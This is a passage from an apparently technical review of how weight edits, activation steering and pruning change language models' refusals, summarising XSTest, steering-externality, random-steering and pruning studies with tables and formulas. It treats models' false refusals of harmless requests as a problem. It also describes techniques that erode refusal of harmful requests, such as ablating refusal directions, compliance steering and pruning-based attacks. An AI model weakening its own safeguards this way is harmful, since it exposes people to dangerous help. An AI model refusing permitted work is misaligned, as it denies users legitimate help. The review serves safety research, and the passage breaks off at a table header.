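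Removing Llama's system prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights, lowered full refusals of safe prompts to 14%, and the model still didn't fully comply with any unsafe prompt. A model can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests without a measurable rise in harmful compliance.

A good XSTest result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the prompts are single English questions. Röttger and colleagues also included the unsafe prompts mainly to check the results on the safe ones, not as a complete safety test.

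### Twelve fewer false refusals

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, computes weight edits from a model's activations on a few examples, using linear algebra instead of an AI agent or further training. One edit aims to reduce false refusals in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with about 4 billion parameters. It reduces the edited layers' output along certain directions by a fraction α, which is the edit's strength. Another edit, in layer 19, aims to strengthen refusal.

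Yao tested the models on all of XSTest and on 456 harmful requests from AdvBench, after setting aside 64 other AdvBench prompts for calibration. The table shows how many prompts each model refused, calculated from the published percentages. The last column is Yao's combined score for safety and helpfulness.

| Model | Safe XSTest prompts refused (of 250) | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused (of 200) | AdvBench prompts refused (of 456) | Combined score |
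|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 13 (5.2%) | 154 (77%) | 452 (99.12%) | 96.91 |
| Fewer refusals, α = 0.45 | 1 (0.4%) | 82 (41%) | 430 (94.30%) | 96.88 |
| Fewer refusals, α = 0.65 | 0 (0%) | 40 (20%) | 378 (82.89%) | 90.65 |
| Strengthened refusal | 24 (9.6%) | 168 (84%) | 455 (99.78%) | 94.86 |

At a strength of 0.45, the edit eliminated 12 of the 13 false refusals, but also 72 refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts and 22 of AdvBench prompts. Increasing the strength to 0.65 eliminated the one remaining false refusal, along with another 42 refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts and 52 of AdvBench prompts. That last gain is uncertain, because a model with no false refusals in 250 prompts could still have a true rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

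The value of the weaker edit depends partly on what users ask. On XSTest, it lowered refusals of safe prompts by 4.8 percentage points and refusals of unsafe prompts by 36 points. If real requests resembled these prompts, users would have to send more than 7.5 harmless but alarming requests for every harmful one before the edit prevented more needless refusals than proper ones. Many services may exceed that ratio. But the calculation counts missed and needless refusals as equally bad, which few developers would accept for requests about weapons or suicide.

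Yao measured a large loss of refusals, but nobody has measured how much harmful help came with it. Yao doesn't say how the replies were classified, and the paper's "attack success rate" is 100% minus the refusal rate. Some of the 118 unsafe prompts that the edited model didn't refuse may have received a warning or a vague answer. Röttger and colleagues found a large gap between missing refusals and full compliance in a Mistral model with a cautious system prompt. A search for stock phrases found refusals in only 67% of its replies to unsafe prompts, but when the researchers classified the replies by hand, only seven out of 200 fully complied.

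### How the combined score hides the loss

Yao's combined score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share $R$ of AdvBench prompts that the model refuses and the share $C$ of safe XSTest prompts that it answers:

$$H = \frac{2RC}{R + C}.$$

For the unedited model and the edit at strength 0.45, this gives

$$\frac{2 \times 99.12 \times 94.8}{99.12 + 94.8} = 96.91, \qquad \frac{2 \times 94.30 \times 99.6}{94.30 + 99.6} = 96.88.$$

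A harmonic mean is sensible for catching extreme models because it gives zero to a model that refuses everything ($C = 0$) or refuses nothing. But when both percentages are close to 100, it is almost the same as an ordinary average. Here $R$ fell by 4.8 points and $C$ rose by 4.8, so the changes cancelled out. The 36-point fall in refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts had no effect on the score because the formula doesn't include those prompts.

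A search that kept the model with the highest combined score would have rejected this edit. But if the edited model had refused one more AdvBench prompt, its score would have been 96.99, higher than the unedited model's.

The ranking changes if $R$ is instead the share of unsafe XSTest prompts refused, so that both percentages come from the same test.

| Model | Score with AdvBench | Score with XSTest's unsafe half |
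|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 96.91 | 85.0 |
| Fewer refusals, α = 0.45 | 96.88 | 58.1 |
| Fewer refusals, α = 0.65 | 90.65 | 33.3 |
| Strengthened refusal | 94.86 | 87.1 |

The edit that strengthens refusal now comes first, although it almost doubled the number of false refusals. On Yao's score, it was two points worse than no edit. Neither formula is right for every service, because each fixes the relative importance of the two kinds of error.

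Yao reports the fall from 77% to 41%, but for another edit it doesn't give the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe half. That edit was one of several versions, each computed differently, and at the same strength it reached 98.63, the highest combined score in the paper. It answered 98.8% of the safe prompts, which implies that it refused about 98.5% of the AdvBench prompts. Without the XSTest figure, readers can't tell whether it is a real improvement or has the same weakness as the first edit.

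### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

An edit can reduce false refusals by making a model better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or just by making it less inclined to refuse. Psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether people can detect a faint signal, because someone who always says "yes" never misses one. They use a measure called $d'$, which in this case would be

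$$d' = z(\text{unsafe prompts refused}) - z(\text{safe prompts refused}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that refused safe and unsafe prompts equally often would have a $d'$ of zero, and better discrimination gives a higher value.

On XSTest, $d'$ is about 2.4 for the unedited model, 2.4 for the edit at strength 0.45 and 2.3 for the edit that strengthens refusal. The second value is rough because it depends on a single false refusal. But the three values are similar, so both edits probably changed how readily the model refuses and had little effect on its ability to recognise harm.

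This would also explain why so little of the loss showed up on AdvBench. Its requests are mostly blatantly harmful, so a model can become much more permissive and still refuse nearly all of them. XSTest's unsafe prompts differ from safe ones by only a few words, and many are probably close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering.

### Separating false refusals from real ones

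Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, had already tried to avoid this problem. They ran a model on 128 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and 128 ordinary ones, and used the difference between the average activations as a "false refusal vector". When they ablated this vector in Llama-2-7B-chat, the model stopped refusing the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. But the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%.

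The vector evidently overlapped with the one behind real refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the overlap before ablating anything. If $w$ is the false refusal vector and $v$ is the vector for real refusals, scaled to length one, they used

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v^\top w)\,v.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new vector is perpendicular to $v$. Ablating it raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse only slightly, from 2.3% to 3.1%, but raised the share of alarming but harmless prompts it answered from 14.8% to 65.6%. A smaller $\lambda$ leaves some overlap with $v$, which makes the model more willing to answer ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish.

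The ablation can be written permanently into the weights, so the method is also a weight edit. The table shows the percentage of prompts that five models answered before and after the ablation. OR-Bench-Hard, OKTest and a difficult subset of XSTest contain harmless prompts. The WildGuard classifier judged whether the models fully complied with prompts in the two harmful sets, so the figures for Llama-2-7B differ slightly from those above.

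| Model | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | XSTest subset (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | JailbreakBench (harmful) | Mixed set (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 3.2 → 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 | 4 → 6 | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 | 3 → 5 | 1.6 → 5.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 | 2 → 4 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
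| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 2.3 → 0.8 |

False refusals fell substantially on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the prompts for computing the vector. The drops on the other two sets were mostly smaller. Across all five models and both sets of harmful prompts, full compliance rose from about 3.0% to 4.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. General accuracy changed by about a point or less.

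For Llama-2-7B, $d'$ between OR-Bench-Hard and the mixed harmful set rose from about 1.1 to 2.0, so this edit seems to have made the model better at telling safe prompts from harmful ones. It also had more false refusals to correct than Yao's edit, since the unedited Llama refused 85% of OR-Bench-Hard, while the unedited Qwen refused only 5% of XSTest's safe half. The last few false refusals may be the hardest to separate from warranted ones.

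The harmful sets in the table, such as AdvBench, consist largely of direct requests and could miss a loss of safety on borderline prompts. Wang and colleagues tested for this with a human evaluation of the edited Llama-2-7B on XSTest. The edited model answered 85.2% of the safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. With SCAN, a rival method that classifies each prompt at run time, the model answered 91.8% of the safe prompts but also 6.5% of the unsafe ones.

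### Retraining that improves both

Some newer methods reduce both false refusals and harmful compliance by retraining the model instead of editing selected weights. ABS-Align, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method for spreading safety over more neurons, reduced both in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-4B, but false refusals rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

*Refuse without Refusal* changes the examples used in safety training. A typical example contains a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", followed by a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Its experiments show that the statement is one cause of false refusals. Models trained on the rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests and were rarely less safe.

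A plausible reason is that the same statement fits every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever it sees a word like "kill". A rationale has to describe the particular harm, and the question about killing a Python process involves none.

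## Steering for useful behaviour and its effect on refusal

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested whether steering a model for useful behaviour weakens refusal even when the developer doesn't intend it to. They built one vector to make chat models more compliant and another to make them write valid JSON, a standard format for data that other programs read. They used only harmless requests to build both. When they sent the steered models plainly harmful requests, all three models refused less often than before. The teams that edited Llama and Qwen for accuracy didn't run this test.

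### Vectors made from harmless requests

Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector from 100 instructions in Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as adding punctuation to a sentence. They paired each instruction with the start of a helpful reply and the start of a refusal, and found the direction in the activations that best separated the two. During generation, they added this direction, pointing towards compliance, at nine layers between 15 and 24.

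For the JSON vector, they ran 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON and averaged the difference in activations. If $u$ is that average scaled to length one, they changed each activation $h$ at a single layer to

$$h' = h + (\bar z - u^\top h)\,u,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average component along $u$ when the prompt does ask for JSON. Every token therefore gets the component it would typically have after a request for JSON, even if the user never made one.

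Both vectors had the intended effect. The table shows percentages before and after steering, each measured on 100 harmless prompts that were not used to build the vectors.

| Vector and measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-7B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance vector: harmless requests refused | 9 → 6 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 1 |
| JSON vector: replies in valid JSON | 61 → 74 | 63 → 69 | 69 → 81 |

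In a comparison, GPT-4 also rated replies to harmless questions higher after compliance steering. A developer who looked only at these results would call the vector a success, but *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) warns that steering methods can look effective in this way while undermining safety.

### How much refusal the models lost

Xiong and colleagues sent each model the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, without rewording them. A classifier counted a reply as compliance only if it was harmful and relevant to the request. The compliance vector raised Llama-3's harmful compliance from 8 requests (2%) to 154 (38.5%), and the model refused two fewer harmless requests out of 100. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's harmful compliance from zero to 46 requests (11.5%). The steered models were also more vulnerable to automated jailbreaks.

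Results were less consistent on SorryBench, a second set of harmful prompts. A small classifier based on RoBERTa and a version of Mistral-7B trained for this benchmark each classified the replies as refusals or non-refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Judge | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RoBERTa | 85 | 79 | 75 |
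| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral | 90 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RoBERTa | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma-7B-it | RoBERTa | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma-7B-it | Mistral | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons, but the measured rates differ widely between the two judges. For Llama-3 without steering, the refusal rate was 25% according to one judge and 86% according to the other. By the Mistral judge's ratings, the JSON vector lowered each model's refusal rate by only three to five percentage points, which could be chance if the test used about 100 prompts.

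The compliance results probably overstate how much harmful compliance a careful developer would cause. Xiong and colleagues tuned the steering strength on Llama-3 for both good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who wanted only fewer false refusals would want the refusal rate on harmful questions to stay high. The vector is also designed to target refusal, and its harmless training examples contain nothing that would make it spare warranted refusals.

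JSON steering is a cleaner test, because its purpose has nothing to do with safety. But the published tables don't include models that were only asked for JSON in the prompt. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether steering reduced refusals or whether Llama-2 refuses less whenever it writes JSON. The abstract of the later conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and makes the weaker claim that harmless steering "can erode" the safety margin. Reasoning vectors are closest in purpose to the accuracy edits, so a loss of refusal from them would be the most relevant result.

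### The first words of a reply

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss by how a refusal begins. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a reply $y$ to a request $x$ therefore splits into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k}).$$

The first part covers the opening $k$ tokens and the second covers everything after them. If safety training mostly affects the opening, a model that starts with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, and one that starts with "Sure, here is" will usually go on to help. Steering would then only have to change the opening. A JSON vector could do this even if it has nothing to do with harm, because a reply that starts with a curly bracket doesn't start with "I can't".

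A modest amount of steering can lower the refusal rate much more for some requests than for others. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of a refusal opening, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2. A 99.9% refusal rate would fall only to 99.3%, but a 90% rate would fall to 55%. The same pattern would fit Yao's edit, which lost far more refusals on XSTest than on AdvBench.

The evidence for the explanation is suggestive. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at each position in 125 harmful replies written by another model. For both Llama-3 and Gemma, the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. However, the measure records only how far the probabilities moved, not which tokens became more or less likely.

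They also propose that steering makes the model's activations for harmful prompts more like those for harmless ones. A simple linear classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. It computes a score $w^\top h$ from the activation $h$. Adding the steering vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, changes that score by $\alpha\, w^\top v$, which can push a harmful prompt over the boundary. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3's activations at layer 30, 60.8% of harmful prompts fell on the harmless side under compliance steering and 58.2% under JSON steering.

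Those two percentages are nearly equal, but the vectors had very different effects on refusal. As scored by the Mistral judge, the compliance vector lowered Llama-3's refusal rate by 56 points, while the JSON vector lowered it by three. Crossing the boundary on this map therefore doesn't predict refusal well. The mapping method also distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat the map as an illustration. The early-token explanation fits the results better, since the compliance vector was built directly from the contrast between two kinds of opening.

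### What a random push does

Any large disturbance might weaken refusal, whatever its direction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), unlike Xiong and colleagues, steered with random vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They added each of 1,000 random directions to every token at a middle layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models had refused.

Averaged over all vectors and requests, harmful compliance rose to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. An automated judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and a human check confirmed 94 of 100 replies that it had labelled harmful. The effect depended heavily on the request. In Llama, the rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. (The first version of the paper put the overall range at 2–27%; the revised version gives 1–13%.)

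The steering vectors were large. Their length was three-quarters that of an average activation vector in Llama and half in Qwen. Even so, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%.

Meaningful directions were at least as harmful as random ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that people can often interpret. Harmful compliance with these directions also averaged 4.6% in Llama, although they were applied at a later layer, where random directions tend to have less effect. On a single request for a bomb-making tutorial, they produced 1 to 4 percentage points more harmful compliance than random directions at the same layer and strength.

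Steering with 817 of the 1,000 components produced a harmful answer to at least one request. The most effective components represented bland concepts, such as brand identity or giving a list of options, so a developer couldn't have spotted them by their labels. No component worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and those that worked on one type of harm often failed on others. A safety test with only a handful of prompts could therefore easily miss a harmful component.

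Disturbance alone probably doesn't account for most of the damage from compliance steering. The rise of 36.5 points in Llama-3 is about eight times the average rise from random steering in Llama-3.1, although the prompts, judges and steering strengths differed. Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that a vector for "self-awareness" also had a large effect, raising harmful compliance in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%.

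The JSON result is harder to distinguish from the effect of adding a random vector. Llama-2's 11.5% is above the average for random vectors, but their effects vary widely, and 387 of the 1,000 tested on Llama-3.1 got harmful answers to at least five requests. Settling the question would require testing random vectors of the same length in the same layer of the same model.

### Can a developer predict the side effects?

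Testing every vector on every behaviour takes a lot of compute, and results from one set-up don't transfer reliably to another. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on two models and found that performance depended on the combination of components. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict side effects from the unsteered model.

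Ong and colleagues first measured the effects they wanted to predict. They listed 67 behaviours, from writing documentation to strictness in refusing, and built a vector for each from about 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. They did this for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The team ran each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four samples each time. Another model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

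The results form a cross-effect matrix. Its entry for steering behaviour $i$ and measuring behaviour $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \beta_{ijp},$$

where $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of the score for $j$ on prompt $p$ as the steering strength increases, and $P$ is the number of prompts. A positive entry means that steering towards $i$ also increases $j$.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Much of the variation came from one broad pattern, in which steering made replies more elaborate or more terse. In the two Gemma models, the effects on safety behaviours mostly fell outside that pattern, so a change in reply length wouldn't have revealed them.

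Steering towards one behaviour often changed a second, while steering towards the second did not change the first or changed it in the opposite direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

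This is a problem for the common shortcut of assuming that a new vector poses little risk if its cosine with the refusal direction is low. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict opposite effects. In these models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. The estimated correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.11, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues similarly found an average cosine of 0.027 between the refusal direction and their 30 most harmful components.

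Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the network. From ordinary text, they fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations a few layers after the point of steering. They also fitted a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates its score from those later activations. The predicted side effect is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i.$$

Fitting $W$ and the probes took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for the full matrix. For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

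These predictions can help decide what to test first, but they can't replace the test. The top tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. Plain cosine similarity got the direction right in 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference in accuracy between the two methods could be chance. Forecasts for the core safety behaviours were even noisier because there were only four such behaviours.

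The study also provides little evidence about compliance with harmful requests, because its safety prompts were borderline or harmless, and many were adapted from the safe half of XSTest. A vector could leave the average score for refusal strictness almost unchanged and still make the model give a few dangerous answers.

### Making the intervention less disruptive

Xiong and colleagues tried to make their compliance vector safer by building a mixed version from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful replies and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. In this experiment, Llama-3 without steering complied with 4% of HarmBench's harmful prompts and refused two of 100 harmless requests. With the original vector, it complied with 36% of the harmful prompts and refused none of the harmless requests. With the mixed vector, it complied with 5% and refused one. The differences in refusals of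 harmless requests are too small to show whether the mixed vector stayed useful or became too weak to do much.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to remove the component of an existing steering vector that accounts for the safety loss. The method first learns such a component for each of three behaviours. Removing the average of these components from a separate sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B cut the rise in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, and the vector still had its intended effect. This is consistent with the cosine results, because a component can damage refusal without pointing along the refusal direction.

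COAST, a method from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, looks for the least disruptive way to steer. Many different changes to an activation produce the same alignment with a chosen direction $d$. With all vectors scaled to length one, COAST searches for the new activation $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\;\; d^\top x = \alpha.$$

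The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from activations on reference text and penalizes movement along directions that the model uses heavily. If all directions were penalized equally, the solution would be to rotate $h$ straight towards $d$, which is a simpler method called Slerp.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models towards answering harmful requests, so higher harmful compliance counted as success. They also wanted to preserve accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At equal steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition. COAST had only a small advantage over Slerp. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 2.1 points in harmful compliance and 0.33 points in accuracy.

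These results show that preserving accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests. COAST kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to about 52% of requests on average. A method that minimises disturbance can still remove refusal efficiently if the chosen direction suppresses it. Ordinary reference text contains few refusals, so $\Sigma$ may give little weight to the directions that refusal needs. Developers could increase that weight, since the method allows any weighting, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one designed to protect refusal.

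### From steering vectors to neuron edits

When an editor writes such a vector into a neuron's output column, the push scales with the neuron's activation and may be much weaker than in these experiments. Suppose residual-stream activations have length 20 and an edited neuron has an activation of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues' push was three-quarters of the residual-stream length, which would be 15 here. To match it, the editor would have to add a vector of length 30 to the neuron's column. If 64 such neurons fired together, as many as Astra edited in each layer, adding a vector of length 0.5 to each column would be enough.

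A weaker push is safer if its direction is random, but not necessarily if the direction represents something in the model. In the Gemma models, Ong and colleagues' pushes were at most a tenth of the typical activation length, yet they produced hundreds of side effects. In a small control experiment, a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The direction therefore probably matters most for a gentle edit, though the size of the disturbance could also matter for a drastic one, such as deleting 40% of a layer's neurons.

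The risk also depends on which layer is edited. Random pushes did the most damage in early and middle layers and much less in late ones. Ali and colleagues pruned layer 10 of Llama-2 to improve sentiment labels, and that layer is about a third of the way through the network, in the more vulnerable range. Edits to the last layer, like the single-neuron edit for mathematics, are outside that range. However, they act almost directly on the choice of the next token, and a small change to the first token may be enough to prevent a refusal.

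An edit's effect on refusal may depend most on when the edit is active. Xiong and colleagues steered every reply from its first token, when the model was choosing between refusing and helping. An edit whose neurons fire only in looping text, or just before a curly bracket in an equation, would usually do nothing at that point. Models that reason before answering are harder to judge, because they may decide whether to refuse much later. Pruning is always active, so it removes whatever the deleted neurons would have contributed, including at the start of a reply.

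A team can measure that contribution before making an edit by running the original model on harmful requests and recording what the chosen neurons add to the residual stream over the first few tokens of each reply. Pruning would remove exactly their combined output from that layer. If that output is close to zero, the edit is unlikely to disturb the opening of a refusal. If it is half as long as the activation, the disturbance is as large as the random pushes that made Qwen2.5-7B answer 3.8% of harmful requests.

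## Pruning to shrink a model while keeping its accuracy

Most pruning aims to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, not more accurate. Developers remove weights until the model's accuracy or perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) gets noticeably worse. Several teams have tested refusal after this kind of pruning, so there is direct evidence of its effect on safety training, which is missing for edits meant to raise accuracy.

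The important comparison is between safety and accuracy at the same level of pruning. If both collapse, the developer will notice and discard the model. A drop in refusals with little change in accuracy is more dangerous because the usual tests don't reveal it.

### How Wanda chooses weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs that those weights multiply, so it can delete a small weight that passes on a strong signal. Wanda, a widely used alternative, scores the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix as

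$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token of a sample text, called the calibration text, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring share of weights in each row.

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.8 and 0.3, and the norms of their inputs are 1 and 10. Their Wanda scores are 0.8 and 3. To remove half of the row, magnitude pruning would delete the 0.3 and Wanda would delete the 0.8.

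The scores depend on the calibration text. If the first input is active mainly in requests for weapons, its norm might be 1 on web text but 20 on harmful requests. With harmful requests as the calibration text, its weight would score 16 and Wanda would keep it. Calibration text is often 128 samples from C4, a collection of web pages. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used these samples for every method that needed calibration text. Web pages contain few refusals, so weights that matter mainly for refusing can get low scores.

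Perplexity is unlikely to reveal the loss of refusals. A model with a perplexity of 5.68 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 5.68 equally likely options. If one token in 10,000 belonged to a refusal, and pruning made each of those tokens ten times less likely, perplexity would rise only from 5.680 to 5.681.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the Wanda pruning method and tested it by removing half of the weights in LLaMA-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning. Both methods were unstructured, meaning they could remove single weights anywhere. A stricter pattern called 2:4 also removes half of the weights but keeps two of every four neighbouring ones, which lets some chips run the model faster. With this pattern, perplexity with Wanda rose to 11.53. Structured pruning is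 stricter still and removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

### Mixed results in 2024

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three leading models using five methods and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. They found that pruning made the models significantly less trustworthy, even when it removed only half of their weights. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, did little harm at four bits per weight but considerable harm at three. Hong and colleagues warn that ordinary performance tests don't reveal the added risk.

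Xu and colleagues measured toxic language and social bias in Llama-2 and Tülu-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, with 10% to 60% of the weights removed. Removing half of the weights from the 7-billion Tülu model lowered its MMLU score from 48.8% to 36.7% with the pruning method Wanda and to 34.5% with GBLM, which also uses gradients. The number of toxic replies to one set of 6,016 provocative prompts fell from about 6 to 3 with Wanda but rose to 22 with GBLM. Bias in question answering mostly stayed the same or increased with pruning. These tests measure harmlessness, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests.

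In contrast, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that moderate pruning could make a model harder to jailbreak. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and inserted each into ten jailbreak prompts. Then they used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights in three 7-billion-parameter models: Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2.

Llama-2, the safest of the three models before pruning, improved most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five types of harm, while Mistral's barely changed. Llama-2 resisted jailbreaks best at 20% sparsity, where its MMLU score was only 0.8 points below the original's. At 30%, it was easier to jailbreak than the original, although its MMLU score had fallen by just 1.3 points. Loss of competence can't easily explain Llama-2's improvement, because Hasan and colleagues counted even irrelevant and inadequate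 attempts to comply as successful jailbreaks. They suggest that pruning acts as regularisation, making the model attend more to the harmful task and less to the story around it.

The benefit was smaller when they pruned the feed-forward layers or all layers, so the result gives little reason to expect neuron edits to improve safety. The benefit also depended on the test. When the same jailbreaks used tasks from AdvBench, the unpruned Llama-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, which left almost no room for improvement, and the version pruned by 20% refused 5,706.

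### Accuracy and refusal at the same sparsity

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) allows a direct comparison of safety and accuracy. It studies how pruning can be used to attack models, but first tests ordinary pruning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows percentages. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for those it removes.

| Pruning | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
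|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0 | 0.3 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 71.2 | 79.6 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0 | 0.9 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3 | 1.1 | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 pattern | 25.0 | 2.8 | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7 | 1.2 | 51.3 | 0.0 |

At 20% sparsity, the rate of successful jailbreaks rose by at most 1.6 points and MMLU fell by less than one point, so there is little sign that pruning weakened safety while accuracy held. At 50%, SparseGPT more than doubled the jailbreak rate, but it also lowered GSM8K by almost 12 points. A developer who allowed only a small loss of accuracy would have rejected that model. The 2:4 pattern removed the same share of weights and did more damage to both safety and accuracy, so sparsity alone doesn't determine the outcome.

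### When a ruined model looks safe

Jailbreaks succeeded least often on the last model in the table, probably because it had lost the ability to write the long, coherent answer that a successful jailbreak requires. It still answered about half of the multiple-choice MMLU questions correctly, but it solved no mathematics or programming problems.

Xu and colleagues saw the same effect in toxicity scores. At high sparsity, the magnitude-pruned model's scores for toxic and disrespectful language dropped close to zero because its output was no longer English, and the classifiers detected no offensive content in the gibberish.

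The error can also go the other way. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful help with the other 10. After pruning, it refuses 40 and tries to answer 60, but 55 of those answers are nonsense. Harmful compliance has halved from 10% to 5%, even though the model refuses far less often. The share of replies without a refusal has risen from 10% to 60%, which greatly exaggerates the harm because most of those replies are nonsense. If the developer then retrained the model to write coherently again, most of the 60 answers might become harmful.

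Magnitude pruning at 50% made Qwen look safer but made Llama-2-7B look far less safe. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports that the share of Llama's replies to harmful requests with no refusal phrase rose from 16% to 60%. Without a check of those replies, it isn't clear how many contained usable help.

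One remedy is to count garbled replies separately. *Imprint Reader* (2026) sorts replies to 1,253 harmful prompts into refusals, non-refusals and garbled text. For some of its models, it also sorts replies to 350 harmless prompts into normal answers, false refusals and garbled text. A rise in garbled replies to both kinds of prompt would point to general damage rather than a change in refusal.

### What the calibration text protects

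Chhabra and Khalili also tested how much Wanda's calibration text affects safety. They removed half of the weights from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calibrating with either ordinary instructions or harmful requests that Llama-2 had refused. The table shows the percentage of 100 AdvBench requests whose responses contained no refusal phrase, first without and then with adversarial suffixes (text designed to prevent a refusal). The last column averages the published accuracies on five tasks, which are available only for the pruned models.

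| Model | Calibration text | Plain requests | With suffixes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
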